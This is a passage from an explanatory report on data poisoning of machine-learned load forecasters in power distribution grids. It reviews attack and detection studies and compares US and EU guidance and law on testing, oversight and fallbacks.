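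Attackers with partial knowledge of the network were the easiest to catch. They changed many values but couldn't make them consistent with each other, which produced large residuals. A test that includes only careless attackers and perfectly informed ones would miss this. The study didn't include training a forecaster on the undetected readings, so it doesn't show how much harm they would do as poison.

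### What 50 studies can and can't tell us

Alsaidlani and colleagues reviewed research on attacks against machine learning in industry. Of the 28 studies that tested attacks, half assumed only a white-box attacker, who knows everything about the model. Another 21% assumed only a black-box attacker and 18% only a grey-box one. The rest tested more than one level of attacker knowledge. Just one study compared white-box and black-box attacks on the same model.

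The review criticizes the reliance on white-box attackers as unrealistic, whereas Arp and colleagues recommend testing against them. A white-box test shows whether a defence still works if an attacker learns its design, but it overstates what a typical intruder could do. A utility estimating its risk should therefore also run a grey-box test.

Only three of the attack studies dealt with poisoning:

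| What the attacker did | Target | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Added generated samples to the training data | A network-intrusion detector | Accuracy fell from 99.8% to 63.5%, and filtering restored it to 96.7% |
| Altered training samples in two ways | Several neural-network detectors | The attacks succeeded 20% to 60% of the time |
| Sent false updates from 20% of the devices | A federated image classifier | Accuracy was 88.9% with a defence in place |

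These three results are not directly comparable, so they don't show that federated learning resists poisoning best. The first measures lost accuracy, the second counts successful attacks, and the third already includes a defence. The attackers also had different access, since the first attacker could write directly to the training set and the third could only send updates. Alsaidlani and colleagues chose not to combine results across the 50 studies for reasons like these.

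The review's count of three is also incomplete, because its search terms, such as "industrial IoT", would miss many papers on load forecasting or electricity theft.

To make future results comparable, the review proposes that every study report four things: attack success with and without knowledge of the model, loss of accuracy for a stated size of attack, computing resources used on a typical edge device, and the false-alarm rate on clean data. For poisoning, the size of the attack should include both the poisoning rate and how far the attacker can change each reading.

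### Simulated grids, old datasets and field data

Most grid experiments use standard simulated networks because utilities rarely publish records of attacks. *Attention-Enhanced Graph Filtering for False Data Injection Attack Detection and Localization* (2026) attributes the lack of public data to security and confidentiality. The study took real load data recorded every five minutes, filled in the gaps to get one value a minute, and then added simulated attacks, so four out of five load values were calculated. Calculated values are usually smoother than measured ones, which could make false readings easier to spot.

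In a simulation, researchers know exactly which readings are false and can overload a transformer without harming anyone. But simulations often simplify the noise in the readings. Hoque and colleagues, for example, gave every type of meter the same level of error, which they list as a limitation. A detector tuned on such data may raise many more false alarms on a street with old meters and missing readings.

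Old public datasets can be even less relevant. Alsaidlani and colleagues found that many studies still use NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15, two collections of general network traffic that don't show how industrial equipment behaves. Good results on these datasets are weak evidence of how well a defence would protect a load forecaster. The laboratory data from Sen and colleagues are much closer to a real grid, but each run lasted 30 minutes, so they can't show how a detector performs in winter or during a heatwave.

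Field data contain real noise, faults and weather, but usually no confirmed poisoning, and some readings that the utility considers genuine may be false. They are best for measuring false alarms and lost accuracy. A utility can combine field data and simulation by adding simulated poison to its own verified readings, checking the effect on equipment in a simulation, and then running the defence on a few dozen gateways for a year without letting it control anything. Urbina and colleagues used simulations, a physical testbed and data from a working control system, and none of the earlier studies they surveyed had used all three.

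### Questions to ask about a claimed result

- What could the attacker change, and did they know how the defence worked?
- Did the researchers poison training data, or only alter the inputs of a finished model?
- Which poisoning rates did they test, and what happened at zero?
- Did the test data come from a later period and from different sites?
- What share of the test data was false, and how many alarms would that mean at a realistic share?
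- How much harm did the undetected attacks do to forecasts and decisions?
- Did a simple method, such as comparing totals with the transformer meter, do just as well?
- Did the defence run on the hardware that the utility would use?

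## What official guidance and law require of grid operators

As of December 2026, no US federal standard or EU law in force specifically requires a distribution utility to test a load forecaster for data poisoning. The official advice on poisoning is voluntary, and the binding rules either cover computer security in general or do not yet apply.

Three advisory documents matter most. The first is a data security sheet that the FBI published with CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and other agencies. In *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), CISA only encourages infrastructure operators to review the sheet. The second, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), was written with agencies from six other countries and covers AI in computers that monitor or control physical equipment.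 The third, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks on learned models for NIST.

The main binding rules are the reliability standards of NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, and several EU laws.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Who it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| AI data security sheet (May 2025) | Advisory | Organisations that use AI, including infrastructure operators |
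| Principles for AI in operational technology (December 2025) | Advisory | Owners and operators of critical infrastructure |
| NIST classification of attacks (March 2025) | Advisory | Anyone who builds, uses or oversees AI |
| NERC's cyber security standards (CIP) | Binding and in force | Owners and operators of the high-voltage grid |
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems in electricity supply | Binding from 2 December 2027 | Providers and users of AI safety components |
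| EU NIS2 directive on network security | Binding through national laws | Medium and large electricity companies, including distributors |
| EU network code on cybersecurity | In force since June 2024, with duties phased in | Companies whose failure could disrupt cross-border electricity flows |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Main duties from 11 December 2027 | Manufacturers of digital products, including gateways |

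### Advice on data, people and fallbacks

The FBI and its partners advise organisations to keep a signed, append-only record of every change to their training data. The training program should check the database's certificate before each run. If the check fails, staff should stop the training and audit the whole database. They should also screen the data before every run that changes a model's parameters. A utility with 5,000 gateways that retrain nightly would need about 1.8 million screenings a year, so they would have to be automatic.

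CISA advises operators to find out where their training data are stored, keep the data under their own control and limit who can change them. It also recommends sending data out of the control network instead of giving an AI system standing access to that network. For the neighbourhood gateway, this could mean copying the readings to a training server that can't open a connection back to the gateway.

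CISA recommends adding poisoning to the threat model and updating the threat model regularly. It also recommends continuously refining learned models with new operating data to make them more accurate. Each refinement gives someone who can falsify readings another chance to poison the model, and CISA doesn't explain how to balance accuracy against that risk.

Some of the advice in the data security sheet needs care when a utility applies it to a grid:

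- The FBI and its partners consider a slow change more likely to be ordinary drift and an abrupt one more likely to be an attack. This may be true on average, but the intruder in the earlier example emptied the street's battery too early by changing the readings by only 1% a day.
- They suggest adding clean data to outnumber a small number of poisoned samples. This may not remove a backdoor, and a gateway with a fixed one-week window has no room for more data.
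- They advise against storing suspicious data from outside sources. For readings from a utility's own meters, quarantine is safer.

Vassilev and colleagues are more cautious about what defences can do. They note that ordinary performance measures usually reveal poisoning that makes a whole model worse, but that poisoning aimed at a few cases is very hard to stop. They cite a proof that defences against attacks on one subgroup of the data have unavoidable limits. In a grid, homes with solar panels might be such a subgroup. To reduce the risk, they recommend access controls, screening and records of where data came from. They do not say how much risk a utility should accept.

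CISA, the main source of advice on human control, tells operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. It suggests using safety thresholds or separate sensors to decide when a person must step in, so operators need not approve every nightly model by hand. The approval gate described earlier could determine when their review is needed.

CISA also recommends that the equipment return to ordinary automation or manual control when performance falls below a set level. Operators should add AI failures to their incident plans and make sure staff can still run the equipment without the model. When buying equipment with built-in AI, they should ask for a way to turn the AI off.

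CISA's guidance is mainly about machine learning and language models, but CISA says operators may also apply its principles to traditional statistical methods used for forecasting, including regression. A utility should apply them to the gateway's simple linear regression, because a linear model is easy to poison.

### Where the North American standards stop

NERC's critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standards are mandatory in the United States once federal regulators approve them, and much of Canada also enforces them. They cover the bulk electric system, which generally means equipment operating at 100 kilovolts or more. US law excludes local distribution from federal reliability standards, so the CIP standards do not apply to most street gateways, household meters and neighbourhood batteries.

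Some distribution equipment is covered because its failure could affect the wider grid. This includes systems that can automatically disconnect 300 megawatts or more of customer demand as part of a required emergency programme, certain protection systems for transmission lines, and equipment needed to restart the grid after a blackout.

This approach can miss the combined effect of many small devices. The gateway's neighbourhood uses 100 kilowatts on average, so 5,000 similar neighbourhoods use 500 megawatts. An intruder on the server that manages all their gateways could influence the forecasts for that whole load. The load exceeds the 300-megawatt threshold, but the threshold applies only to emergency disconnection, so it wouldn't bring the forecasters under the standards.

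The standards also leave a gap for delayed harm, because they cover a computer or device only if its failure or misuse could affect the bulk grid within 15 minutes. A poisoned forecaster may do no harm until the next evening, or until the pattern that triggers a backdoor appears months later. A transmission operator's training archive could fall outside the standards for the same reason, even though it contains readings from equipment they protect.

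For covered systems, the standards require controls on access, software changes, suppliers and recovery, all of which make poisoning harder. CIP-012 protects real-time data sent between control centres, but not data sent from a household meter to a gateway. CIP-015 will require companies to monitor traffic inside their most important networks, with the first deadline in October 2028. None of these standards sets a test for poisoned training data.

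State regulators oversee most US distribution utilities, and cyber security rules vary by state. In 2024 the regulators' national association, NARUC, published cyber security baselines for distribution systems and small energy resources. The baselines are voluntary unless a state adopts them.

### When the EU AI Act applies

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses (European Union, 2024) includes safety components in the supply of electricity, and it doesn't distinguish between transmission and distribution.

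The rules for these systems were due to apply in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Operators of systems already in service by then must comply only if they later change the design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

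Nightly retraining changes a forecaster's parameters but probably not its design. A private utility that installs a forecaster in November 2027 might therefore avoid the rules for years. If the same forecaster counts as a safety component, a private utility that installs it in January 2028 would have to comply.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate their training data, and it explicitly mentions data poisoning. It doesn't set a poisoning rate that a model must withstand or prescribe a test.

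Article 15 also requires developers of models that keep learning in service to limit the risk that biased outputs will affect later training data. For example, if a utility slows electric-car charging whenever the load forecast is high, the recorded load falls, and the next model may learn to underestimate load. The same feedback could hide or strengthen the effect of false readings.

The 2026 amendments let a product satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15 by meeting the relevant requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements and classifies smart-meter gateways as critical. The change should reduce duplicate paperwork, but a manufacturer can't know every data source that a utility will later use for training.

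### Is a load forecaster a safety component?

The European Union narrowed the definition of a safety component in the same amendments. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system used only for convenience, efficiency or better performance, with no bearing on safety, doesn't qualify.

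The provider decides the intended purpose, so the wording of a product description could matter. A street forecaster sold as a way to prevent transformer overloads may have a safety function, while one sold as a way to charge the battery with cheap electricity looks more like performance optimisation. The provider can't avoid the rules through wording alone, because they also cover systems whose failure would endanger health and safety.

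Recital 55 of the Act describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property. One example from the European Commission is AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. The Commission's draft guidelines contain more examples, but it says the list is incomplete and may change. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary of the draft by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, calls the route to high-risk status narrow.

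I think most load forecasters will fall outside the high-risk rules. On the example street, the forecaster protects the transformer only indirectly, by charging a battery, and a fuse or relay still disconnects the street in a serious overload. A learned model that replaced the relay's fixed settings would be a much clearer example of a safety component. A forecaster could also qualify as a safety component if its area had no other protection, or if an outage there would endanger patients on medical equipment. Utilities should get legal advice on such cases before buying the system.

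The AI Act might not cover very simple forecasters, such as linear regressions, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of an AI system exclude some basic statistical predictions. An attacker could still poison such a forecaster as easily as a more complicated model.

### EU network-security rules

The EU's NIS2 directive covers some of the electricity distribution that the NERC standards leave out. It applies to medium and large electricity companies and requires them to manage cyber risks, control access, secure their supply chains and prepare to recover from incidents. Member states had to put it into national law by October 2024, but several missed the deadline. The directive doesn't mention poisoned training data, but a utility that depends on a learned model should include poisoning in its risk assessment.

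A company must give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month after that. An incident is significant if it causes or could cause severe disruption or financial loss, or considerable harm to others. The nine-day attack in the earlier example overloaded one transformer for an hour and left nobody without power, so the utility might not have to report it. If regulators don't hear about small cases, they will struggle to learn how common poisoning is.

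The network code on cybersecurity adds stricter duties for the companies that matter most to cross-border electricity flows. National authorities identify these companies by the effect a cyberattack on them could have. The companies must assess their risks every three years and apply common security controls to their important systems. The code may apply to a large distributor without covering its street gateways.

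### Applying the rules to the street forecaster

The table compares two private distribution utilities that use the same learned forecaster on their street gateways. One is in the EU and is large enough for NIS2 to apply.

| Task | US utility | EU utility |
|---|---|---|
| Control access to gateways and their management server | Advised, unless the state requires it | Required |
| Sign readings and record their origin | Advised | General security duties apply, but none names training data |
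| Screen the data before every training run | Advised | Advised now, and possibly required from December 2027 if the forecaster is high-risk |
| Take measures against poisoning | Advised | Required from December 2027, where appropriate, if the forecaster is high-risk |
| Keep a fallback that doesn't use the model | Advised | Continuity planning required, but no specific fallback |
| Let a person oversee or stop the model | Advised | Required from December 2027 if the forecaster is high-risk |
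| Report a cyberattack | Required if it interrupts grid operations | Required if the incident is significant |

If the EU's AI Act applies, the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. A utility that builds its own forecaster is the provider. If it buys the forecaster, it should still ask the vendor who will check the training data after installation, because the vendor may have tested only the original model.

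None of these documents answers several questions that the utility will face:

- How many false days must the forecaster withstand?
- How far may a retrained model move from the frozen one before somebody has to investigate?
- Who should verify the trusted reference set, and how often?
- How long should the utility keep copies of each night's training window?
- How should it approve a model that updates every hour?

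The utility has to set these limits itself, based on what the equipment can tolerate. It should write down its reasons, because a regulator or court may later ask whether its precautions were reasonable.

### Should regulators require poisoning tests?

A general requirement to test models leaves too much room for weak tests, such as an accuracy check that a backdoored model would pass. A specific rule could require the utility to replay one, two and three days of false data, a slow change of 1% a day, and a backdoor that appears only in live readings. The utility would then report the effects on overloads and customers as well as on forecast error.

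Existing standards don't yet make it easy to require defenses against data poisoning. CISA notes that current international AI standards mostly suit ordinary business computing, not operational technology. A rule based on a few known attacks could also encourage utilities to defend against those attacks and ignore others. Regulators would also be imposing a cost to prevent an attack that nobody has publicly documented on a working grid.

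Cost is a serious concern for utilities in the United States because state regulators decide which distribution costs customers pay through their rates. Regulators may reject spending they consider unnecessary, and a voluntary test is harder to justify than a required one. A utility may also wait years for its next rate review. Many utilities can earn a return on new equipment but not on annual testing, which gives them a reason to prefer buying hardware.

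US federal regulators have allowed special rate treatment for some voluntary cyber security spending since 2023, but only in the rates they regulate, which mostly cover transmission and wholesale power. The EU network code lets grid companies recover the costs of complying with it through network charges, if those costs are reasonable, efficient and proportionate. Neither clearly covers data poisoning tests on a street gateway.

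The cost per customer depends heavily on the size of the utility. If a testing programme needed three engineers at $200,000 a year each, a utility with a million homes would pay 60 cents per home a year. A utility with 20,000 homes that needed only one engineer would pay $10 per home a year. Adding transformer meters, at an assumed $1,000 for each street of 200 homes, would cost both utilities a one-time $5 per home.

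Vendors could reduce this difference by running the main tests once for each product and sharing the results with every buyer. Each utility would still need to test the model on its own data, but it could replay readings it already has.

I would start by requiring these tests for models that control equipment without a person's approval and could cause customers to lose power. Regulators should agree in advance how utilities can recover the cost. For a forecast that an engineer only consults, voluntary tests are probably enough for now.
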